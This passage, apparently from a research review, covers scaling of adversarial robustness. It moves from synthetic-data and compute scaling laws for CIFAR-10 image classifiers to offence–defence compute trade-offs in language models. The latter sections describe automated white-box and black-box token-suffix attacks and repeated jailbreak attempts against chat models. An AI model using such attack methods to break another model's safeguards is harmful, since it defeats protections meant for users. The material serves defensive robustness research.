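For CIFAR-10 they took 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 itself came. Robust accuracy rose to 62.5%, against 55.4% for the published TRADES model, and natural accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. The first 100,000 pictures gave about half of the gain. On SVHN, they could compare assigned labels with real ones, using attacks of 4/255:

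| SVHN training images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% | 19.4 |
| 73,000 labelled and 531,000 unlabelled | 97.1% | 86.0% | 11.1 |
| 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% | 11.1 |

Real labels added less than half a point, and the extra images cut the gap by more than eight points. This is some of the best evidence that robust models need more data, because the gap narrowed while natural accuracy rose.

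Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019). Their network had 54.1% robust accuracy when trained on 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, compared with 55.5% when all the images had labels and 32.5% when it trained on only the 4,000 labelled ones. Even when about half of the assigned labels were wrong, robust accuracy fell by less than ten points.

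Uesato and colleagues had mixed results with web images. Under a strong attack, the TRADES model had 52.58% robust accuracy. Adding 200,000 Tiny Images raised this to 53.35% with a network of the same size, but adding 500,000 lowered it to 48.99%, and natural accuracy fell to 78.34%. They attribute the drop to the many pictures in the larger set that belong to none of the ten classes. Their filter ranked pictures by the confidence of a classifier trained only on those classes. Carmon and colleagues, who improved robustness with 500,000 pictures, had trained their classifier with an eleventh class for irrelevant pictures, which may explain the difference.

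Uesato and colleagues also found that their network could no longer fit the enlarged training set under attack. Increasing its depth from 34 layers to 106 raised robust accuracy from 53.35% to 56.30%. With enough data, robustness can therefore be limited by the network's capacity rather than the number of examples.

### Generated images

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced it with images from a generative model trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They labelled the generated images with an ordinary classifier, then trained a robust network on a mixture of generated and original images.

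This is surprising because the generator was trained only on those 50,000 images. Gowal and colleagues argued that the extra images need to be varied and different from the originals, but not necessarily realistic. To test this, they fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million samples, which looked like coloured blurs. Adding one blur for every four real images still raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. Edits such as blanking out patches or recolouring produce images too close to the originals, which may be why they had added little to adversarial training beyond the usual random flips and crops. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, from the same year, found that such edits help when the developer also averages the network's weights over the course of training.

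Diffusion models produced much better images. They start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Gowal and colleagues used samples from an early diffusion model, DDPM, to reach 66.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best earlier results were 57.14% without extra data and 65.87% with real web images, so generated images could replace the real ones without reducing robustness.

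In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) switched to a newer diffusion model, EDM, and measured how the number of generated images affects robustness. They trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 passes of 50,000 images each, regardless of the size of the generated set, so training compute stayed the same. The table gives accuracies under AutoAttack.

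| Generated images | Robust accuracy at its best | Robust accuracy at the end | Natural accuracy at the end | Gap at the end, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% | 82.59% | 37.3 |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% | 85.47% | 36.6 |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% | 89.48% | 30.4 |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% | 90.89% | 27.4 |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% | 91.15% | 26.6 |

Robust overfitting had almost disappeared when the training set reached 500,000 images. The first million images raised the best robust accuracy by nine points, and the next 49 million raised it by another 1.2. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network was too small to benefit more from the additional images.

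Longer training also helped, but only with the generated images. With 20 million of them and larger batches, going from 400 to 2,400 passes raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 passes lowered robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%, even with early stopping. Synthetic data therefore helps partly because it lets developers use more computation without overfitting.

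Their best results came from 50 million images and a larger network, WRN-70-16. Earlier results for the same network show how much each generation of synthetic data added:

| Test set | Generated images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% | 28.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 million from DDPM | 88.74% | 66.11% | 22.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 million from EDM | 93.25% | 70.69% | 22.6 |
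| CIFAR-100 | None | 60.86% | 30.03% | 30.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 million from DDPM | 63.56% | 34.64% | 28.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 million from EDM | 75.22% | 42.67% | 32.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the first generation of diffusion images narrowed the gap between natural and robust accuracy by more than five points. The second raised both accuracies by about the same amount, so the gap barely changed. On CIFAR-100, natural accuracy rose more than robust accuracy, and the gap ended up wider than it was without generated images. More and better data made these models more robust, but if they had simply lacked data, we would expect the gap to have kept shrinking.

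### Image quality

The usual score for the quality of generated images is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). To compute it, researchers run real and generated images through Inception, a standard image network, and record its internal features. They then compare the means m and covariance matrices C of the two sets of features:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

A lower FID means the generated images are closer as a group to the real ones, and the score is zero when the two sets have identical statistics. FID doesn't measure whether any single image looks right or has the right label.

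Wang and colleagues varied FID by changing the number of EDM's denoising steps. They did this for a version that receives the desired class as an input and for one that doesn't, whose images a classifier has to label. Each robust network was a WRN-28-10 trained with a million generated images.

| Denoising steps | FID, class given | Robust accuracy, class given | FID, no class given | Robust accuracy, no class given |
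|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Even poor generated images, with an FID above 35, gave about three points more than no generated images. Lowering FID from about 36 to 2.5 added another five points, but lowering it further to 1.8 added only half a point. Five repeated runs of one setting varied by about 0.12 points, so the differences between 20 and 40 steps are small but probably real.

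FID captures only part of what makes generated images useful for robust training. Class-conditional images with an FID of 2.48 produced a more robust network than unconditional images with a better (lower) FID of 1.96, probably because the class-conditional images had more reliable labels. Bartoldson and colleagues later included image quality in their scaling laws for robustness.

The generator's training data also matters. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, robust accuracy was 21.56% without generated images. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised it to 23.40%, while adding a million from a generator trained on the full ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. The second generator had seen many more real pictures, so most of that gain came from new information rather than from resampling TinyImageNet.

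*Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) notes that all the top models for adversarial robustness on RobustBench now use synthetic data, but that generated images still differ from real ones in quality and appearance, which limits their value. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use a diffusion model's internal features to give the classifier an extra learning signal during adversarial training. This improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and worked best when combined with synthetic images, so the features evidently hold useful information that a classifier does not learn from the generated images alone.

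### When more data widens the gap

Some theoretical results go against the data view. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) compared an adversarially trained model with an ordinary one, testing both on unaltered examples. They proved that in the Gaussian data model, and in a similar one with binary features, more training data can widen the gap between the two trained models before starting to narrow it.

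Whether this happens depends on the strength of the attack used in training. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) distinguishes three cases. More data always helps when the attack is weak. When the attack is of medium strength, more data first helps, then hurts, then helps again. When the attack is strong, more data hurts, except perhaps briefly at the start.

An example with one feature shows how more training data can make a robust model less accurate on unaltered data. Suppose the feature's true average is 0.2 for class +1 and −0.2 for class −1, with noise of standard deviation 1, and the attacker can shift it by 0.25. A simple linear model trained against this attacker uses the feature only if its measured average, after multiplying by the labels, is more than 0.25 from zero. With 4 examples, the measurement is so noisy that the model uses the feature with the right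 sign 46% of the time and with the wrong sign 18% of the time, so on balance the feature helps. With 100 examples, these figures are 31% and almost zero, which is slightly better. With 1,000, the model uses the feature only 6% of the time, and with 10,000 almost never, because the measured average has settled close to 0.2. Ignoring the feature is correct against an attacker who can reverse it, but the model loses information that helped on unaltered data.

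In this example, natural accuracy falls because the attack is stronger than a useful feature. The standard attack budgets for images are small, and the large experiments on CIFAR-10 show no such decline. Wang and colleagues found that natural accuracy rose by more than eight points as the set of generated images grew. Uesato and colleagues did lose accuracy when they added images, probably because the added images included irrelevant ones.

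Carmon and colleagues' results allow a more direct check, since they also trained an ordinary network with the 500,000 extra images. Its natural accuracy rose only from about 96.0% to 96.4%, while the robust network's rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. The gap therefore narrowed from about 11 points to under 7, whereas in the theory more data can widen it. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* reports that more data can also hurt in adversarial training itself, so the effect may appear with stronger attacks or other datasets.

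## The case that returns to training compute are small and capped

More parameters and more images both raise robust accuracy, but both require more computation. Two studies fitted scaling laws for CIFAR-10 to estimate how much robust accuracy a given amount of training compute yields. Both concluded that the returns are small, and the second also predicted a ceiling. They measured compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs during training.

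### A power law for robust accuracy

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 Wide ResNets in four sizes, from 36 million to 266 million parameters, using more than ten thousand GPU hours. They varied the loss (plain PGD training or TRADES), the activation function, the number of attack steps per update (1, 2, 5, 7 or 10) and the length of training (100 passes through the data, or 400 with averaged weights). Some models also trained on a million synthetic images.

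The runs spanned a hundredfold range of compute. Debenedetti and colleagues divided this range into 19 bins, picked the model with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each bin, and fitted a power law to these winners:

accuracy = C × FLOPs^α

The best fit had α = 0.01 and R² = 0.76, so the curve accounts for about three quarters of the variation among the winners.

With α = 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, raising it from 60% to 61.4%. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70%, a factor of 7/6, takes (7/6)^(1/α) = (7/6)^100, or about five million, times the compute.

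This figure depends heavily on rounding, because any exponent between 0.005 and 0.015 rounds to 0.01. The same ten-point gain would take about 30,000 times the compute at 0.015 and about 20 trillion times at 0.005. The experiments can hardly distinguish these exponents. Over a hundredfold range of compute ending at 60% accuracy, accuracy rises by 2.7 points if α is 0.01 and by 4 points if it is 0.015.

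An exponent for accuracy looks small partly because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The step from 60% to 61.4% reduces the error rate from 40% to 38.6%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.015 for error, but that is still small. Debenedetti and colleagues add that compute helps far more in ordinary training, but they cite this as a known result and did not fit a law to ordinary CIFAR-10 models for comparison. Electricity use rose almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

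The exponent also reflects how little data the models had. Each run used the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and at most a million synthetic ones, so extra compute went into larger networks, stronger attacks and more passes over the same images. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that accuracy rose faster with compute when they included synthetic images. They also trained a regression model to predict AutoAttack accuracy from the training settings, and the most useful inputs were synthetic data, the choice of loss and the number of parameters. Results depended strongly on the loss and on weight averaging without synthetic images, but adding the images made these choices matter less and network size matter more.

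Results from Wang and colleagues support the same conclusion. With a million generated images, doubling the training length (and the batch size) raised a WRN-28-10 from 63.35% to 63.96%, or about 2 points per tenfold increase in compute. With 20 million images, a sixfold increase in training length gained more than twice as many points per tenfold increase. A law fitted to runs with a nearly fixed supply of images therefore understates the gain from extra compute when the supply grows too.

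### A recipe that would not reproduce

One of the 320 models repeated a recipe by Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, a WRN-70-16 trained for 400 passes with a million synthetic images and ten-step TRADES. The published robust accuracy was 63.58%, but Debenedetti and colleagues got 59.92%, and the best of all their models reached only 60.14%. They had written their training code from scratch, and they checked it against the original paper and the released code without finding the cause. They concluded that these methods may depend on small details of the training setup.

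A shortfall of 3.7 points is large compared with the effect being measured. Under the paper's own scaling law, closing it by increasing compute alone would take about 380 times as much.

The published score was probably not a fluke. Wang and colleagues list a model from another team with the same architecture, number of generated images and number of passes, and it scored 63.74%. But Debenedetti and colleagues are not the only team to fall short of a published score. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) adapted code released by earlier teams and kept the same settings, but could not explain why their WRN-28-10 reached only 64.40% when Wang and colleagues had reported 67.31%. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, matched Wang and colleagues' result with 67.42%, though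 they used a different optimiser. Unexplained differences between implementations can therefore change scores by about three points, and they affect any fit that mixes results from several teams.

### Laws with a floor

Bartoldson and colleagues increased data along with compute. They trained eight Wide ResNets, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and each network saw almost every image only once. The images had seven quality levels, with FIDs from 35.5 to 1.65 (lower is better). Their more than 200 runs used from about 2 × 10¹⁷ to 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

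For a network with N parameters that sees D images, they found to within 1% that:

FLOPs ≈ 7822 × N × D

Training a language model is usually estimated to take 6 operations per parameter per token, because a forward pass takes about 2 and a training step takes as much compute as 3 forward passes. A convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, so a forward pass takes about 290 operations per parameter, and a step of adversarial training takes as much compute as 27 forward passes.

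Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted the results in three ways. The simplest, an envelope fit, draws a power law through the lowest loss achieved at each level of compute. It handles one image quality at a time and sets no floor on the loss.

What can be called the additive law adds image quality to the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used for language models:

L = A/N^α + B(1 + FID)^ζ/D^β + E(1 + FID)^ε

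The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and ε = 0.16. Since ε is positive, worse images raise the floor, from 0.48 for perfect images (an FID of zero) to 0.56 for the best generator and 0.67 for one with an FID of 6.8. Since ζ is negative, worse images also shrink the part of the loss that more data can remove. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the constants on four of the seven image sets. The law predicted the losses well on two of the others, but it fitted poorly when they included the worst set.

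The third fit, a bottleneck law, covers all seven sets. In it, poor image quality limits how far additional images can reduce the loss, so a network trained on bad images stops improving early.

The fits roughly agree on how to divide a growing compute budget. With good images, the additive law implies that the best network size grows as FLOPs^0.48 and the best number of images as FLOPs^0.52, so with ten times the compute, the network should be about three times as large and train on about three times as many images. Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly the same split for language models. With the worst images, the envelope fit gives exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, so with ten times the compute, the network should be more than five times as large but train on less than twice as many images, because additional bad images are worth little.

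### Dividing a fixed budget

The previous record holder illustrates the effect of these exponents. Wang and colleagues trained this network, which has 267 million parameters, for 2,000 passes of 50,000 images each, or 100 million images in all. By the formula above, this took about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. A network with 79 million parameters needs 3.4 times less compute per image, so it can train on about 340 million images with the same total compute.

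The table applies the additive law to both networks and to a third that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with the same amount of compute. It uses the published constants, which are rounded, and an FID of 1.65.

| Parameters | Images seen | Loss from network size | Loss from limited data | Floor | Predicted loss | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 267 million | 100 million | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.561 | 0.733 | 70.69% |
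| 178 million | 150 million | 0.070 | 0.099 | 0.561 | 0.730 | 71.41% |
| 79 million | 340 million | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.561 | 0.728 | 71.59% |

Limited data added more to the earlier record holder's loss than limited network size did. Shrinking the network and adding images balances the two contributions and slightly lowers the total loss. The predicted improvement was about 0.4 points of accuracy, and the measured improvement was 0.9. Better images may explain part of the difference, since Bartoldson and colleagues used three image generators. The result also tests the scaling law, because they had excluded small networks trained on large sets of good images from the fit.

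The 79-million-parameter network also takes less than a third as much compute to classify an image. A developer can reduce this further by training a network half the best size. That raises the training compute needed for the same loss by only about 10%, though the smaller network has to be trained on about 2.2 times as many images.

This moderates the capacity view. Under adversarial training with a fixed compute budget, the largest network that can be trained is not the most robust, and the models that held robustness records before 2024 were too large for the number of images they were trained on. Size still matters, because the best network size grows with the budget about as fast as the best dataset size.

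### The predicted plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues used their scaling laws to set a new record. Their 366-million-parameter network, trained on 500 million images (300 million of them distinct), reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images. The network classifies images only 32 pixels wide, yet training it took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, roughly one twenty-eighth of their estimate for Llama 7B. That was nearly seven times the compute used for the 79-million-parameter network, and it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.1 points.

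Returns are low because the floor makes up more than three quarters of the predicted loss in the table above, and compute can only reduce the rest. Under the additive law, ten times the compute reduces that part by about 24%, even when the budget is divided in the best way.

To turn losses into accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their runs:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

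Putting the floor of 0.48 into this line gives 89.8%, the predicted plateau near 90%. This assumes unlimited compute and an unlimited supply of perfect images. With images from the best generator tested, the floor is 0.56 and the plateau is only 84%. The constants in the bottleneck law imply lower plateaus, about 87% for perfect images and about 79% for the best real generator.

The plateau is close to the accuracy that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for people looking at the same attacked images. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs even with unlimited perfect data, about 700 million times the compute of their record run. They estimate that 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 would need about 3,000 years to do this. They conclude that progress has to come from better training algorithms and architectures, because scaling the current recipe would take too much compute.

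### How far the curves can be extended

The two studies' scaling laws are hard to compare, although their conclusions sound similar. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted accuracy with no upper limit, and they varied the recipe but barely increased the data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the TRADES loss with a floor, and they kept the recipe fixed while increasing the data.

The training recipe makes a large difference even at equal compute. Debenedetti and colleagues' most compute-intensive runs used roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and their best model reached 60.14%. Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10, trained with 20 million generated images, used about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and reached 67.31%. This seven-point gap is about five times what a tenfold increase in compute would add under the power law.

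A later fit gives a third shape. Stalder and colleagues plotted published AutoAttack results, including those of Wang and of Bartoldson, against training compute and drew a straight line through them:

robust accuracy in % = 4.21 × log₁₀(FLOPs) − 14.98

The next table extends all these curves. The power law starts from 60% at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The additive law assumes the best division of each budget. Its figures are for accuracy under PGD attacks, so AutoAttack accuracy would be about one percentage point lower.

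| Training compute (FLOPs) | Power law, α = 0.01 | Straight line | Additive law, best real generator | Additive law, perfect images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 61% | 69% | 70% | 74% |
| 10²¹ | 62% | 73% | 73% | 78% |
| 10²³ | 65% | 82% | 78% | 83% |
| 10²⁵ | 68% | 90% | 80% | 86% |
| 10³⁰ | 76% | over 100% | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | over 100% | over 100% | 84% | 90% |

The power law has already failed as a forecast of what the field could achieve. It gives 62% at 10²¹ FLOPs, but Bartoldson and colleagues' model reached nearly 74% with that much compute a few months after the law was published. The law's exponent describes one set of recipes with little data.

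The straight line and the additive law for real images agree to within about a percentage point at 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOPs, the range of the largest published runs. At 10²⁵ FLOPs they differ by ten points. The line reaches 90% there, using a hundred-thousandth of the compute that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated 90% would require. The trend must flatten at some point, because the line passes 100% a little above 10²⁷ FLOPs, but the runs used to fit it don't show where.

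Bartoldson and colleagues' own fits show the same uncertainty. Their envelope fit describes many of the same runs without a loss floor. With 10²⁵ FLOPs and images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50, or about 88% robust accuracy by their conversion line. The additive law predicts a loss of 0.61, or about 80%. The accuracy ceiling therefore comes from the choice of formula, not from the runs alone, though the choice is reasonable because the same kind of formula has worked well for language models.

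The two laws with a floor also give different estimates of the compute needed. With perfect images, reaching 85% would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs under the additive law and about 5 × 10²⁷ under the bottleneck law, using the published constants. Both laws fit the measured losses well, and their floors differ only slightly, 0.48 against 0.52. That small difference changes the required compute more than a thousandfold because 85% is so close to the ceiling.

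The conversion from loss to accuracy is another weak point. Bartoldson and colleagues' straight line fits their runs closely (R² = 0.98), but the plateau lies at losses far below any they observed. They trained with label smoothing, which rewards a network for giving the correct class a probability of about 90% instead of 100%. A network that did this on every image would have a loss of about 0.1 and no errors. Part of the loss floor may therefore reflect how confident the networks are, and the line may not hold near it.

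These curves become less reliable the further they are extrapolated. The record run used about six times the compute of the largest run behind the additive law, which predicts nearly 74% accuracy against PGD at that compute. The network scored 73.71% against the harder AutoAttack, so the prediction was good, if slightly low. Forecasts for another factor of ten or a hundred with the same recipe seem reasonable, with a gain of two or three points per tenfold increase at first, then less. The figure of 10³⁰ FLOPs lies about four billion times beyond the largest fitted run, while the fitted runs span a factor of only a thousand. The exponent of 30 could be off by several units in either direction, so the figure is best read as a sign that this recipe will not reach 90% with any realistic amount of compute.

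### Results since 2024

In 2025, Wu and colleagues beat Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% by replacing the Wide ResNet with a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts each picture into small patches and learns how they relate to one another. Transformers had done badly in adversarial training on small datasets because they overfit, but using 50 million generated images solved that problem. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for two sizes of network, B and the larger L. Relative compute is estimated from training speed on the same hardware.

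| Network | Passes | Relative compute | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 1 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 3.3 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 3 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 16 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

From the first row to the last, robust accuracy rises by 3.7 points for 16 times the compute, or about 3 points per tenfold increase. The new architecture therefore improves about as slowly as large Wide ResNets do. However, ViT-B/2 scored 0.6 points higher than the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues after the same number of passes, with just over half as much compute per image. The score of 74.97% is consistent with the predicted plateau, which is at least four points higher on every estimate. But Bartoldson and colleagues derived that plateau from Wide ResNets alone, and nobody has fitted a comparable law to transformers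 on this task.

The rows also show that increasing network size and training length together helps more than increasing either alone. With 2,000 passes, the larger network gained 0.9 points. Training it five times as long gained another 2.8, or about 4 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 1.7 for network size alone and 2.5 for training length alone.

Changes in method can replace some of the compute. Huang and colleagues used a diffusion model's internal features as an extra training signal and raised ViT-B/2 from 71.31% to 72.03% with the same images and the same number of passes. With a WRN-28-10 and a million generated images, their method reached 64.09% after 400 passes, while the standard recipe reached 63.96% after 800. These gains are small in points, but at current rates of return, achieving the first by scaling alone would take about 70% more compute. That figure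 does not subtract the compute used to run the diffusion model.

Two reports from 2026 describe larger gains from networks whose answers are partly random. Stalder and colleagues add noise to each image and then smooth it, both in training and when the network answers. For networks of the same size, this raised robust accuracy under standard AutoAttack from 71.41% to 74.32%, or to 73.00% under a version designed for random defences, but natural accuracy fell from 93.04% to 90.12%. They suspect part of the gain comes from hiding useful gradients from the attacker. The advantage also shrank as networks grew and trained longer. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust and 86.81% natural accuracy for a network built from oscillating units and never trained on attacked images. With another setting, the same network had 92.10% natural and 0.02% robust accuracy.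 RobustBench excludes random defences, and neither result can be placed on the same curve as the others.

Studies of related tasks also find diminishing returns or suggest that the scaling laws depend on the training method. On CIFAR-10, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that certified accuracy flattens as training gets longer and that each doubling of the dataset helps less than the one before. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that the robustness of text-search models followed a scaling law in network size and data size only after adversarial training. For language-model classifiers, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) estimated how much compute a defender needs to push an attack's success rate below 10%, which depends on how much compute the attacker uses.

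## The case that attackers gain more from compute than defenders

The scaling laws for CIFAR-10 predict how robust accuracy rises with the defender's compute while the attack stays fixed, for example at 40 steps of PGD. But attackers can use more compute too. On this view, a defence should be judged by how much attack compute it withstands, and the main question is whether extra compute helps the attacker or the defender more.

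In computer security, a system's work factor is the effort needed to break it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should report it for language models, because a success rate can hide whether the attacker needed one attempt or ten. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that an attack counts as a success if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to hold across many models, datasets and adaptive attackers. Some of the attackers' apparent lead may therefore come from the higher standard of proof for defences, not from compute.

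### An experiment on language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest test of this view. The test used two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The Pythia models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so size is almost the only difference between them.

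Most of the experiments turned these models into binary classifiers. The six tasks were to detect spam, tell whether a film review is positive, pick the more helpful of two conversations, pick the more harmless of two, check whether two passwords match, and say which of two words is longer. Even the smallest models did well on most tasks before any attack (98% on spam), so models whose sizes differ a thousandfold can be compared. In a seventh task, Qwen2.5 chat models received harmful requests, and another language model judged whether they had answered.

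The attacker could add a short string of tokens to the end of the text. Howe and colleagues used three automated attacks: a white-box attack, a black-box attack that needs only the model's outputs, and a weaker black-box baseline.

For the defence, they used adversarial training in rounds:

1. Attack examples from the training set, using the current model as the target, and add 200 attacked examples to a pool.
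2. Draw 1,000 examples, up to 80% of them from the pool and the rest unaltered. Favour attacked examples that are recent or that the model gets badly wrong.
3. Train the model on these examples with their correct labels.
4. Save the model and start the next round with a stronger attack.

Accuracy on unaltered text usually held steady or improved, whereas adversarial training makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images. But most of the tasks were easy, and an attacker who can only add a few tokens at the end leaves the rest of the text intact.

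### What size changes

Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on only some tasks. On film reviews, the white-box attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on word length. In the generation task, larger models were consistently more robust, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the safety training that chat models receive.

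An earlier report on the same project, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* by Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024), found that chance had a large effect on the robustness of undefended models. Changing the random seed, or starting from a nearby pretraining checkpoint, could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold.

Adversarial training produced clearer trends. On several tasks, five rounds cut the white-box attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer adversarial examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more total compute because each pass through a larger model takes more computation.

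*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* quantifies this trade-off by reanalysing the public data for Pythia models up to 2.6 billion parameters. The number of training examples needed to cut the white-box attack's success rate on spam to 10% falls as N^−0.42, where N is the number of parameters, while the compute needed rises as N^0.60. A model ten times as large therefore needs about 62% fewer examples but four times as much compute. The 95% interval for the compute exponent is 0.42 to 0.78, and estimates of that exponent for the other three tasks range from 0.35 to 0.49.

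Comparing models by round is not quite fair to small ones. To keep spending similar across sizes, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds and the largest five, and strengthened the training attack from 8 to 64 steps over each model's full run. After five rounds, the largest model had trained against 64-step attacks, while the smallest had faced attacks of only about 13 steps. The 2024 experiments avoid much of this problem because models of different sizes trained against 10-step attacks, and larger models still learned faster. On film reviews, three rounds were enough to bring the success rate of a 30-step attack below 50% on the larger models, but it was still around 50% on the smaller ones after ten rounds.

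Larger models need fewer attack examples but more compute for each one, so their advantage depends on whether examples or compute is scarcer. If people have to write the attacks by hand, examples are probably scarcer, and larger models come out ahead. If a computer searches for the attacks, needing fewer examples does not make up for the extra compute each one takes.

### How success grows with attack compute

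Attack success rose smoothly with compute for every attack and model size, both before and after adversarial training. Howe and colleagues described the trend with straight lines on a chart of the logarithm of the odds of success against the logarithm of attack compute. If ρ is the success rate and κ the compute, such a line means:

ρ / (1 − ρ) = c × κ^a

The constant a measures how quickly extra compute raises an attack's success rate. With a = 1, an attack that succeeds 1% of the time would succeed 9% of the time with ten times the compute, 50% with a hundred times and 91% with a thousand times. A defence that looks almost perfect against a small attack may therefore fail against a larger one, and under the formula success never stops rising with compute. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in repeated attempts to jailbreak models that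 handle text, images and audio, which means getting them to comply with requests they should refuse. The negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts.

Extra compute often helped attacks less against larger models, but on the spam task the black-box attack gained more from it against larger Pythia models than against smaller ones. Adversarial training made attacks less successful at every level of attack compute. An attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute on each email succeeded half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after a small amount of it.

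### When the attack changes

A defender rarely knows which attack to train against. Howe and colleagues found that models of all sizes trained on the white-box attack also became more robust to the weaker black-box attack. When the white-box attack inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When it inserted them at the start, no model reliably stayed robust, though this test used only one random seed. The models may have learned to ignore strange text near the end, which would explain this pattern.

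Results conflict on whether larger or smaller models benefit more from training against a weak attack. The 2024 report found that training on the weak baseline protected only the larger models against the white-box attack. The 2025 experiments found that small models benefited more, with the attack's success rate falling from above 95% to below 75%. In the reanalysis, the white-box attack's success rate stayed above 10% against every model trained on the weak baseline, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. More compute did not make up for training on too weak an attack in this setting.

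### The offence–defence slope

To compare the two sides directly, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute spent on adversarial training, D, against the compute an attacker needs per input for a 2% success rate, A. Both axes are logarithmic, and each model size has its own line. A line with slope s means:

A = k × D^s

At a slope of 1, an attacker has to double their compute whenever the defender does. The slope was below 1 for every model size, and lower still when the attack differed from the one used in training. Slopes varied between models, so the table uses 0.8 as an illustration. At that slope, when the defender doubles their compute, the attacker needs only 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 times as much as before.

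| Defence compute | Attack compute for 2% success | Attack compute per unit of defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 251 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 63,000 | 0.06 |

If attacker and defender increase their compute at the same rate, the attack's success rate gradually rises above 2%. The defence still has an effect, since a thousandfold increase in training compute means the attack needs 251 times as much compute.

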